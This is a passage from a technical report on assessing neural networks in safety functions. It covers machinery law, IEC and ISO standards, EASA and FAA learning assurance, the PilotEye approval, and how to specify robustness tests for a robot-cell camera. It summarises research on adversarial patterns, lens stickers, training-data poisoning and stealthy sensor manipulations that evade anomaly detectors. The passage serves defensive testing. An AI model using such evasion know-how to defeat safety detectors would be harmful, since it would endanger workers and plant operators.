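| Network built into the makers' own robot cell and never sold separately | A notified body must assess that system, though not the whole cell for this reason | The robot cell is not on the list, so the makers may assess it themselves |

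The dispute currently makes little practical difference for the separate camera. EUROGIP noted in August 2026 that no harmonised standards on AI existed under the Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer could hardly claim that standards covered every relevant requirement. A text distributed by the German science news service idw likewise says that missing standards push more AI systems into third-party assessment.

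On the narrow reading, the built-in network does not need third-party assessment. It might also fall outside the future AI requirements, because the delegated acts will cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, and that classification depends on compulsory third-party assessment. The same camera could then need assessment by a notified body if a supplier sells it but not if a machine builder makes it. That would be a poor result for safety, because the worker in front of the arm faces the same danger in both cases.

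A cautious maker would involve a notified body in both cases. The maker could also buy an assessed sensor, since the machine would not need a new third-party assessment merely because it contains one. Buyers should check when the certificate was issued. Certificates under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but according to the Commission's draft minutes, manufacturers must still meet any applicable new requirements on AI or cybersecurity, and a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate covering only those requirements.

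### Standards an assessor will use

IEC 61508 is usually the background to an assessment, but machine builders more often apply the machinery standards IEC 62061, which uses SILs, and ISO 13849, which grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. The robot cell's SIL 2 target corresponds to performance level d, which has the same range of dangerous failures per hour. Process plants use IEC 61511 for systems such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a vessel rises too high.

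The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 rates "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. This entry concerns software that uses AI to correct its own faults, although readers sometimes take it as a ban on neural networks. The standard has no checklist for a trained image classifier, so an assessor has to judge whether the makers' evidence achieves what a checklist would have achieved.

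ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, structures that judgement by classifying both the AI technology and how it is used. At usage level A1, AI forms part of the safety function and can make its decisions automatically. At level C, AI is outside the safety function but may affect it indirectly, and at level D it is separated well enough to have no effect. The robot cell's network is at A1 as long as it alone decides whether the arm stops. If the makers add a certified laser scanner that reaches SIL 2 by itself and can stop the arm independently, the network can move to level C or D and only slow the arm earlier. The assessor will then concentrate on the scanner and its separation from the network. If the network can overrule the scanner, for instance to let a driverless cart pass, it returns to A1.

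A technical report like TR 5469 contains information but no requirements, so nobody can strictly comply with it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025, so a supplier who claims to follow it should name the exact draft or edition.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural network robustness. Part 1, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. A further part on statistical methods was in preparation in 2025. The makers can use the series to show an assessor that they chose a recognised method and applied it properly, but it doesn't prescribe a perturbation set or a pass mark, so they have to derive these from the hazards in the cell.

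Conventional sensors are easier to assess. To check the detection capability of a light curtain, a tester moves a rod of specified diameter through the beams. No single test object can represent every worker, posture, coat and lighting condition that the camera must handle. An assessor would therefore want the makers to specify the operating conditions, explain how the test images cover them and justify the amount of testing. The makers should also cover random disturbances and deliberate attacks in separate reports, and show how the stop function behaves when the network's output is wrong.

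### What plant operators and nuclear regulators expect

An operator may have to refuse a product that its manufacturer can lawfully sell. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand AI's particular risks, use it only where it has a clear benefit, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. They also warn that AI such as large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these environments.

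The guidance is voluntary, and much of it concerns data flows and suppliers, but it is still useful in procurement. An operator can ask whether a product contains AI, whether staff can switch the AI off, and what the plant does when the model is unavailable. From December 2027, European operators of high-risk systems in energy or water supply will also have legal duties. Gorenflos López lists competent human oversight, monitoring, incident reporting, advance notice to employees, and logs kept for at least six months.

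For conventional cybersecurity, operators use IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. They group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control the connections between zones. The standards' security levels run from 1, protection against casual or accidental violations, to 4, protection against attackers with sophisticated means and extensive resources. These levels are unrelated to SILs, which concern how often a safety function fails, not the resources of an attacker.

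In the robot cell, IEC 62443 would help prevent an intruder from replacing the model's weights or feeding it a recorded video of an empty doorway. It would also make the model harder to steal and use to design an attack. But the printed pattern crosses no network boundary and reaches the model as a genuine image from an authenticated camera. The plant needs protection against both kinds of attack, and a certificate under IEC 62443 cannot replace a test with physical patterns.

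Nuclear plants have their own regime. The Machinery Regulation excludes machinery specially designed for a nuclear installation if complying with the regulation could undermine nuclear safety. In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They recommend starting from established nuclear safety and security engineering and matching the scrutiny to the consequences of failure and the AI's autonomy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strategic plan for AI distinguishes four levels, from systems that give people insight, through collaboration and supervised operation, to full autonomy. None of these documents provides a ready-made approval route for a neural network in a reactor protection system. A model that helps engineers sort inspection images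 is much easier to justify, because a person still decides and the existing protection system still works if the model is wrong.

### Certificates for AI components

Invanta's SIL 1 camera sensor suggests that an AI-based stop function can be assessed at the lowest safety integrity level. The robot cell's makers could not reach SIL 2 simply by installing two of these sensors, because if one missed a worker in a dark coat, the other would too.

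A certificate's scope matters as much as its level. A chip maker's certificate for a processor covers hardware faults and the chip's development, but not the neural network a customer runs on it. A certificate for a company's AI management system covers the organisation, not any particular product. In some camera systems, a conventional distance measurement might perform the certified stop function while a neural network adds convenience features outside the certified scope. A buyer should look for the assessment body, the standard and its edition, the exact safety function, the versions of the hardware, software and weights, the permitted operating conditions and the exclusions. If the certificate doesn't mention deliberate attacks, the buyer should assume nobody assessed them.

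### The robot-cell maker's file

The Machinery Regulation requires the makers to keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after the cell goes on the market or into service. The regulation sets the minimum contents, but it was not written with neural networks in mind. For example, it lets authorities request the "source code or programming logic" of safety software, but it defines source code as something humans can understand, which does not describe several million weights well. The makers should archive the weights anyway, because nobody can reproduce the tests without them.

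The list combines the legal minimum with the further evidence that an assessor of this network would reasonably expect.

- **Description and intended use:** drawings and circuits, the position of the camera, the permitted lighting and clothing, and the uses that the makers exclude.
- **Risk assessment:** the hazards of the moving arm, foreseeable misuse, malicious attempts, the protective measures and the remaining risks. It includes the patterned jacket and explains who might use one.
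- **Legal classification:** the reasons for treating the frozen network as self-evolving or not, the resulting assessment route and any correspondence with the notified body.
- **Safety requirements:** the stop function, its maximum response time and its SIL 2 target.
- **List of standards:** each standard with its edition, the parts applied and the alternative solution wherever the makers depart from it or no standard exists.
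- **Hardware and software evidence:** failure-rate calculations for the camera, computer, controller and switches, together with the development records for the conventional software.
- **Data and training record:** the origin of the images, the people and conditions they show, the labelling checks, the training procedure and the known limitations. For machines that rely on sensor data, the regulation itself requires a description of the data, development, testing and validation where appropriate.
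- **Performance and robustness reports:** results on unaltered images, under natural disturbances and under attack, with the perturbation sets, the attackers' knowledge and every failure. The tests use the camera and computer that customers will receive.
- **Security evidence:** protection of the weights and software, access rights, the record of interventions and the five-year version log.
- **Fallback tests:** results with the lens covered, the computer switched off and the network forced to answer "empty".
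- **Production and change control:** checks that each cell contains the approved version, and a list of changes that require new tests.
- **Instructions and declarations:** the limits of use, the remaining risks, the user's own function test, certificates for bought components and the signed EU declaration of conformity.

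## Evidence required for aircraft systems

Manufacturers can bring most factory machines to market on their own declaration, but aircraft equipment needs approval from an aviation authority, which is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both examine the development process as well as the product. Neither has finished its rules for neural networks that perform safety-related functions on board aircraft, so the first applicants have had to agree on a method with the authorities while developing their products.

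Aviation's counterpart to the SIL is the design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A to E and depends on the worst consequence of a failure. Level A applies to failures that could destroy the aircraft, B to hazardous ones and C to "major" ones, such as those that significantly increase the crew's workload. Level D applies to failures with minor effects and E to those with none.

### Why ordinary avionics assurance does not fit

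Developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. They write down what the software must do, refine each requirement until a programmer can turn it into code, and record which requirement each piece of code implements. If a unit must sound an alert when another aircraft comes within 500 metres, an auditor can ask to see the line of code that compares the distance with 500 and the tests at 499 and 501 metres.

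In a network that finds aircraft in camera images, the intended behaviour emerges from the data, and engineers cannot link individual weights to requirements, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which have an interest in a workable approval route.

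DO-178C also requires developers to measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have executed. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. Level B adds every outcome of each decision, and level A adds the conditions behind each decision. This is useful for conventional code because an unexecuted statement indicates either a missing test or code that doesn't implement any requirement.

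The measure is almost worthless for a network. Every image passes through the same multiplications and additions. The rule that replaces negative results with zero does involve a decision, but a single image typically produces both outcomes thousands of times. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage. In the robot cell, a photograph of an empty doorway could reach full coverage without providing any evidence that the network recognises people.

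Existing standards still work for the rest of the product, including the code that reads the camera and the electronics that run the network. Regulators therefore need a method for the trained part and a way to connect it to the rest.

### Learning assurance

EASA calls its method learning assurance. In a 2021 paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency argued that assurance should shift towards the data and the learning process. It said the main challenge is to guarantee that a network trained on samples will perform adequately on new data. EASA defines learning assurance as all planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, and it must be sufficiently robust and generalise well enough.

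EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a Zurich company that builds camera-based flight software. Their first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a system that guides an aircraft to a runway. EASA described the project's report as a first major step in defining learning assurance. The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft. It covered what the first had left out, especially moving the trained network from the training computers to the computer on the aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is the public version of those results.

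The arrangement gave the agency access to the problems of a real product, but it also let a future applicant help design its own assessment. The second report states that it creates no expectation of later approval. It also mentions a white paper with compatible findings by DEEL, a separate French-led group, so the method does not rest on Daedalean's view alone.

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. The left arm descends from requirements to design and code, and the right arm rises through tests of each level. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The middle column of the table follows Cima and colleagues, and the right-hand column applies each step to the robot cell, using invented details.

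| Step | What the developers do | Robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Derive the network's requirements from those of the whole system | Recognise a person up to 5 metres away in light from 50 to 1,000 lux |
| Data management | Collect, label and process separate data for training, validation and testing | No worker appears in more than one of the three sets |
| Learning process management | Choose the metrics, candidate designs, selection rule and training computers in advance | The share of missed people decides, not overall accuracy |
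| Model training | Train the candidates, compare them on the validation data and select one | One of twelve networks wins |
| Learning process verification | Measure the selected network on the test data and study its failures | Most misses involve dark coats in front of the dark cabinet |
| Model implementation | Convert the network for the product's own computer | Each weight shrinks from 32 bits to 8 |
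| Inference model verification and integration | Check performance, running time and memory use on that computer | Three more people are missed than before the conversion |
| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data met the requirements and that the team used them correctly | A reviewer finds no night-shift images in the training data |
| Requirements verification | Test the complete system | The arm stops in time |

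Because the data take the place of a written specification, developers have to set requirements for how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the data must be, then verify that the data meet those requirements. They also document every step from the raw recordings to the delivered weights, so an auditor can trace an odd result to its source.

Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A data set is representative if it has the same mixture of situations as real use, and complete if it includes every relevant situation. If one entry in a million involves a dark coat in front of the dark cabinet, a representative set of 10,000 entries will almost certainly contain no example, so the makers must stage some. The staged cases are then far more common in the data than in the factory, so the test score no longer directly gives the failure rate in real use.

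### Evidence of generalisation and robustness

A network generalises if it performs about as well on new inputs as on those its developers used. One of EASA's objectives, LM-04, asks for quantifiable bounds on this. The simplest bound applies to one finished network tested on n images drawn independently from the conditions of use. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

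true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

If the network errs on 1 per cent of 10,000 test images, then at 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) its true error rate is at most about 2.2 per cent. If the team instead tries 100 networks on the same images and keeps the best, its result may be partly due to luck, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(100/δ) and the bound rises to about 2.9 per cent. Cima and colleagues warn that developers can invalidate the guarantee if they evaluate several models on the test data without careful control.

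The formula applies to networks of any size, but the result depends on how the images were sampled. Ten thousand successive frames of one approaching aircraft provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent images. A bound calculated from the training data would also have to allow for the enormous number of functions the network could have learned, which often makes it too loose to use. EASA had set objectives that nobody yet had a routine way to meet, so it commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to study practical methods for generalisation, data quality and robustness.

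To demonstrate robustness, applicants have to show that performance holds under all foreseeable conditions, which Bezzecchi and colleagues say include small input perturbations, noise, and adverse or abnormal situations. Extensive tests on difficult data provide much of the evidence. EASA is also following work on formal methods, which researchers have already applied to collision-avoidance networks. Applicants define their own suitable performance metrics, so "robust" has no fixed numerical meaning across projects.

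The implemented network needs its own evidence because it differs slightly from the one the team trained. Engineers may have rounded its weights, merged operations or moved it to a different type of processor. EASA expects them to document each conversion and show that it has not degraded the network's behaviour. If they later change the processor, they must analyse which parts of the assurance work to repeat. The agency prefers applicants to rely on evidence from the final, frozen network and as little as possible on the training software. An applicant who wants credit for the training tools must qualify them too.

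Developers and auditors also need enough insight into the network to investigate its errors, and pilots need understandable information at the right time. The system must record data for monitoring and accident investigation.

EASA will initially accept the method only for networks trained offline on labelled examples, and only below levels A and B. An applicant cannot lower the network's level by arguing that it is a small part of a larger system.

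### From concept papers to rules

EASA has published this guidance in concept papers, whose scope is based on how much of a role the AI leaves to people. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI can decide or act under human oversight, and level 3 AI, or "advanced automation", may run with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the DAL, and a level 1 system can still have serious consequences if it misleads a pilot.

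A concept paper is non-binding guidance, but EASA can make it binding on an applicant through a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a technology that the ordinary specifications do not cover. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), one such condition, requires applicants who embed a neural network in certain small aircraft to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper (December 2021). The second edition of the concept paper (March 2024) extended the guidance to level 2.

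Permanent rules are further off. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposal to bring aviation into line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at levels 1 and 2. The comment period closed in March 2026. AVweb reported that in September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments.

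The first proposal does not yet adapt the rules for individual fields such as aircraft design or air traffic management. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to do this, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, but had not issued it by September. Aircraft suppliers therefore still work with special conditions and case-by-case agreements.

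EASA (2026) released a proposed third edition of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules) and level 3. The agency is exploring operations with no human present, although no level 1 cockpit product is yet on record as approved.

### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

Europe and the United States usually recognise each other's approvals with the help of shared standards such as DO-178C. In 2019, the American-based engineering body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning, which will be numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324.

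Its central concept is the machine learning constituent, which is one or more trained models and the data processing they need, treated as a single unit for assurance. Developers apply the W-shaped process to the constituent, and keep the usual safety assessment at the system level above it and the usual standards for the software and hardware below it. The first edition covers only supervised models that do not learn in operation, up to level C.

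*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, treats a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. On this view, a network has no failure rate, because only the supporting hardware fails at random. But the slides also call the approach performance-based and refer to error acceptance. No image classifier gets every input right, so in practice "correct" must mean that the model meets its performance requirement.

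The standard's publication date has moved repeatedly. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are planned for June 2027, so applicants may have the requirements six months before the official examples.

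The standard's scope is a bigger problem for an adversarial-robustness team than its date. The draft presented in August 2025 leaves out information security, which a new subgroup was only beginning to study. EUROCAE plans a separate report on security concerns, but listing concerns falls well short of defining a test method. If the robot cell's makers applied this standard, they would consider steam, poor light and dirty lenses, but they would need a separate security analysis to address the jacket printed to fool the camera.

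EASA expects applicants to consider the subject. In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, it lists cybersecurity among the evidence for an AI-based system and asks how operators will detect cyber threats and misuse (EASA, 2026). Both points are sensible, but a laboratory could not tell from them which altered images to test.

### The FAA's position

The FAA started later than EASA, in about 2021 or 2022. EASA writes general guidance first and then applies it to products, while the FAA takes individual products through its existing process and expects general standards to follow. When a product raises a new problem, the applicant and the FAA agree on the method in a document called an issue paper.

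The agency's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use, and puts learned AI first. It favours lower-risk settings, such as experimental aircraft, and narrow functions with limited consequences. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the designers.

An early case is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot using a small neural network instead of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins documented the network, its operating conditions, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed in an issue paper how this evidence could satisfy the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present the project as proof that existing processes can handle machine learning.

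This case is easy because the function is at level D and the old algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any test input, which no algorithm can do for a photograph of the sky. An agreed issue paper also settles only the method of showing compliance, and the applicant still has to produce the evidence before the product is approved.

The FAA's main objection to ARP6983/ED-324 is that the draft concentrates on how people develop a network and not enough on the finished one. It wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics:

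- how closely the outputs agree with the expected ones
- behaviour inside and outside the operating conditions
- the expected error in use
- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

Both sides have a good argument. Tests cover only a tiny share of possible inputs, so careful data work adds confidence about the rest. But a team can follow every step and still produce a poor network. On adversarial robustness, the FAA has the better case, because data management records don't show how a finished network responds to an attack. The FAA's term "sensitivity" would still need a strict definition, because tests with random changes to inputs rarely find the changes that an attacker can calculate.

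EASA worries more about the schedule, because it needs the standard to support its own rules. The industry fears having to do the work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and mutual acceptance of findings until the standard is ready.

### PilotEye, from application to audits

Both authorities have tried out their ideas together on PilotEye, a traffic detector for small aeroplanes developed by Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne. Conventional traffic displays depend largely on signals from other aircraft, but birds and many gliders, drones and balloons send none. PilotEye uses a camera and a neural network to detect objects in the sky and shows them to the pilot, who decides what to do.

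Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft model. EASA is validating the work at the same time. The target is level C. As the applicant, Avidyne oversees the project and is responsible for most of the hardware. Daedalean is responsible for the algorithms and one programmable chip.

The expected approval date slipped repeatedly. Daedalean's *Robust & Safe*, a roadmap from about 2022, gave 2023. In November 2024 the trade publication AIN (2024) reported that EASA's approval appeared on track for the end of that year. By June 2025 the date was the end of 2025, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, which reads like company material. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, later spoke of a traffic detection system "potentially certified early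 in 2026", as summarised in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. The summary does not name the system, but PilotEye fits the description.

As of early December 2026, no public record shows that either authority has approved PilotEye. In September, *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) still presented it as one of the products that companies are bringing to general aviation. EASA's paper from the same month names no approved AI system. An approval could have gone unreported, but that is unlikely because PilotEye's makers expected to make history with it.

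The audits give a better idea of progress than the forecasts. Aviation authorities normally review software in four stages: the plans, the development work, the verification and the final evidence. By June 2025, three and a half years after the application, the regulators had completed two. *Daedalean PilotEye*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, put the start of the third in summer 2025. Starting the verification review that late made approval by the end of the year look optimistic.

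### What the years went into

Part of the time went into creating the method. Avidyne applied in the same month that EASA published its first concept paper, and each authority issued a project document on the neural network in April 2022. The guidance then changed during the project, and the joint standard was never published. Early on, Avidyne's president, Dan Schwinn, told Aerospace Testing International that the system's novelty put the date at some risk.

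Daedalean also put a large effort into its data. It divided the world into regions and flew aircraft over deserts, mountains and other terrain in Europe and the United States. Its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said the company verifies the network on a separate dataset and then locks it (Scerri, 2025, *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*). For the auditors, the team also has to track each piece of training and test data from its source through labelling.

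Much of the remaining work would be familiar to any avionics company. Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* describes engineers who break requirements down into smaller ones, analyse how each part could fail and ask whether the system might add to the pilot's workload. Testers create hundreds of scenarios by varying the positions of the two aircraft, the weather and the surroundings, and combine real video with simulation. The company explains that if evidence of work is missing, regulators treat the work as not done. No published account divides the delay among these tasks, so the neural network's share of it is unknown.

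In 2025 Daedalean and its partner Moog flew a test helicopter around a 70-nautical-mile circuit without satellite navigation, using cameras to find its position, detect traffic and guide the landing. A supplier's description of PilotEye's sister product for helicopters, on SourceHere, mentions more than 1,200 hours of flight tests. Even if the detector had made no dangerous errors in 1,200 hours, that would support only a claim of less than one such error in about 400 hours, at 95 per cent confidence, so the approval has to rest mainly on the other evidence.

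Gouverneur also stresses that the network is deterministic, which is useful because an engineer can reproduce an error by replaying a recorded image. AOPA's article concludes that the system is always predictable. This goes too far, because nobody can predict from determinism alone whether the network will recognise a glider it has never seen.

### Why a modest advisory function came first

Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* calls PilotEye "a modest beginning". Its modest scope makes it a plausible first case. If the detector misses a glider, the pilot is still looking out of the window, roughly as they would be without it. The network cannot steer the aircraft, and other traffic equipment keeps working. Level C also keeps the product within the limit that EASA has set and the joint standard will share.

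A detector that only advises the pilot can still cause harm. Frequent false alerts distract pilots from looking outside or lead them to ignore the display. If the detector works well for months, pilots may rely on it too much and look outside less. EASA's September paper warns about both too much and too little trust, and adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. The safety assessment therefore has to cover how pilots behave with the device as well as how often it misses something.

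The robot cell has no equivalent of the pilot. When its network misses a worker, nobody else is watching the doorway, ready to press the stop button. Approval of PilotEye would therefore give the makers a method but little support for their SIL 2 claim. A network that controls the aircraft would be a closer parallel. Daedalean's roadmap once scheduled such a network for 2024, in an emergency landing system at level B. The company holds that moving from level C to level A needs more verification but the same implementation steps. The committee behind ARP6983/ED-324 has not yet agreed on guidance for that extra verification.

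## Turning "robust" into a testable requirement

Neither European law nor the aviation authorities specify which altered images a laboratory should test, so the manufacturer has to write that part of the requirement. The manufacturer can first name the hazard and describe the operating conditions, then decide who might interfere and how, choose perturbation sets to match, and set a pass level based on the hazard.

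### The error that can injure someone

In the robot cell, the hazard is the moving arm, and the network contributes to an injury only when it outputs "empty" while a person is in the opening. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this error. If each of the ten daily entries lasts a minute, a network that always outputs "empty" is right for more than 99 per cent of the day. Unnecessary stops need a separate limit because frequent stops give workers a reason to bypass the camera. Late outputs are also dangerous, so the requirement should apply to whether the arm stops in time rather than to single images.

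### Operating conditions as measured ranges

A requirement that a system work in "normal lighting" is too vague to test. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) printed an image that a recognition network mistakes for a stop sign. The image fooled the network in 85.4 per cent of video frames in sunshine (about 18,000 lux), 74.7 per cent under cloud (about 7,000 lux) and 47.8 per cent at night (about 80 lux). *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports 25,000 to 30,000 lux on the sunny afternoons of its own experiment. A result holds for the brightness measured during the test, and "sunny" is too vague to specify it.

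In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) propose writing operating conditions as a table of parameters with ranges and distributions. Following EASA, they keep one description for the whole system and a more detailed one for the network. Developers use the network description to check whether their data are complete and representative, and to decide what the network should do with inputs outside the range. Car makers use "operational design domain" for the system's conditions, but EASA uses it only for the network's.

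The values in this table are invented for the robot cell.

| Condition | For the whole cell | For the network |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 50 to 1,000 lux at the opening | The same range, with the share of working hours in each band |
| Dust | Normal dust from grinding, no steam | A test chart behind the opening keeps at least 60 per cent of its contrast |
| Vibration | Arm at any speed | Motion blur of up to 3 pixels |
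| Clothing | All issued workwear, including winter coats | Clothing of any brightness, including the same brightness as the cabinet; boxes that hide up to half the body |
| Sensor ageing | Camera replaced after five years | Up to twice the noise of a new camera and up to 50 dead pixels |

The right-hand column lists quantities that engineers can measure in the images. A laboratory could not test against "normal dust" alone, because the same dust can lie harmlessly on the floor or cover the lens. The requirement also has to state whether the limits apply together, because a dark coat in front of the dark cabinet is hardest to see at 50 lux through a dusty lens. Five conditions at three levels each give 243 combinations, which a team can stage in a test cell.

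### Who could interfere, and with what access

The operating conditions cover disturbances that nobody intends. For deliberate ones, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a common vocabulary. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks on predictive models by four features:

- **Stage:** a poisoning attack interferes with training, and an evasion attack alters the inputs of a finished model.
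- **Goal:** an integrity violation produces wrong answers, an availability breakdown prevents timely ones, and a privacy compromise reveals the model or its data.
- **Capability:** the attacker may control training data, the model, inputs in use ("testing data") or source code, or may only submit queries. A sixth entry, "label limit", describes attackers who cannot change the labels of training data.
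- **Knowledge:** a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker something in between.

Applied to the robot cell, the vocabulary gives a short list of threats.

| What someone alters | Who has access | NIST's description | Where the makers deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene: a printed pattern on clothing | Any worker or visitor | Evasion | Robustness requirement |
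| Sensor: a sticker on the lens | Cleaners, maintenance staff | Evasion | Robustness requirement |
| Data link: a recording of an empty doorway | An intruder on the plant network | Ordinary cyberattack, outside the taxonomy | Security requirement |
| Training data: people labelled "empty" | A labelling contractor | Poisoning | Data requirement |
| Weights file | A service technician, a software supplier | Model poisoning | Security requirement |

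NIST's taxonomy also leaves out failures that no attacker causes, so a team that relied on it alone would miss both dust and the recorded video.

A worker at the opening does not know the network's weights but can see whether the arm stops, which amounts to query access. The makers should still give their testers full knowledge of the network. Vassilev and colleagues explain that white-box attacks mainly test a system against the worst case, and the results stay valid if the weights leak.

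A threat model copied from a research paper would probably cover only the first row or two. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft.

Their worry about training data has some support. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained eleven detectors on normal records from a water-treatment test plant, then added attack records to the training data as if they were normal. They measured the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. Adding attack records equal to 1 per cent of the clean data cut the score of one of the best detectors from 0.874 to 0.305. A simpler statistical method started at 0.813 and never lost more than 0.045. The experiment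 used one plant and kept the data for setting alarm thresholds clean, and a skilled attacker could choose more harmful records. Even so, the highest score on clean data is a poor reason to pick a model if an outside firm labels the images.

### Why the list of sensors matters

The threat model for a plant with many sensors must specify which sensors an attacker can alter. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) studied detectors for water distribution that learn how readings normally vary together and raise an alarm when new readings do not fit that pattern. They assumed an attacker who has already disturbed the plant and falsifies readings to hide the disturbance.

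On a test installation with 82 sensors, the detector recognised 68 per cent of the attack data. Replacing every reading with an old, normal one cut that share to 7 per cent and required no knowledge of the detector. In a simulated network with 43 sensors, the same attack backfired until the attacker controlled about 40 of them, because the old readings contradicted the genuine ones. On the test installation, an attacker who knew how the detector worked cut detection to 12 per cent by altering only four of the 82 sensors. The requirement "resists an attacker with access to some sensors" could therefore describe a strong detector or a nearly useless one.

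Tests with random faults can miss a detector's weakness to deliberate manipulation. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) used a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Their detector flagged 82.8 per cent of random corruptions of a single channel. They then paired groups of one to four channels with four predictions, such as the condition of the pump. For 64.7 per cent of the pairs, an attacker who controlled those channels could slightly shift the prediction while leaving the detector's output unchanged to a first approximation.

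Such a blind spot does not guarantee a working attack. A search of 680 cases found 94 in which a false "healthy" result got past the alarm. To find these sooner, the team ranked the cases by how little evidence would reach the detector per unit of harm. Ten checks in this order found a median of four failures, compared with none in random order. A simpler ranking that left out the detector also found four, so the new score is more useful for explaining a weakness than for locating it.

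### Perturbation sets that match the cause

Research on images mostly uses two mathematical sets. Let δᵢ be the change in the i-th brightness value. The first set limits every change separately, and the second limits the total:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, or √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ r.

Both are easy to calculate with and allow fair comparisons between networks. They suit small electronic noise, but they fit haze and stickers badly.

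Haze or a film of dust pulls every pixel towards one brightness. If a share t of the contrast remains and the haze has brightness g, each value x becomes t·x + (1 − t)·g. With t = 0.8 and g = 200, a dark coat at 20 rises to 56 and the cabinet behind it rises from 30 to 64, so the person is fainter but still visible. The first set includes this image only if ε is at least 36. But with an ε that large, the set also includes an image in which every pixel of the coat rises from 20 to 30 and matches the cabinet. The person is then invisible, so no network could pass the test.

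A limit on the total has the same problem with a sticker. Suppose the sticker covers 40 by 40 pixels and changes each of its 4,800 values by 100 steps, for a total of about 6,900. Painting out the whole coat, which covers 60 by 150 pixels, changes 27,000 values by 10 steps each, for a total of only about 1,600, so any limit that allows the sticker also allows the change that erases the person.

The makers should instead describe each set by its physical cause. For haze, the lowest remaining contrast and the range of haze brightness are enough. For a sticker, the set allows any printable colours within a region of limited size and no changes elsewhere in the image. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists many other physical attacks on sign recognition, including stickers on the camera, projected light, lasers and shadows. Each would need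 its own set or a written reason for leaving it out.

Testers can search for patterns on a computer, but they should print the best ones and carry them past the production camera.

### What counts as a successful attack

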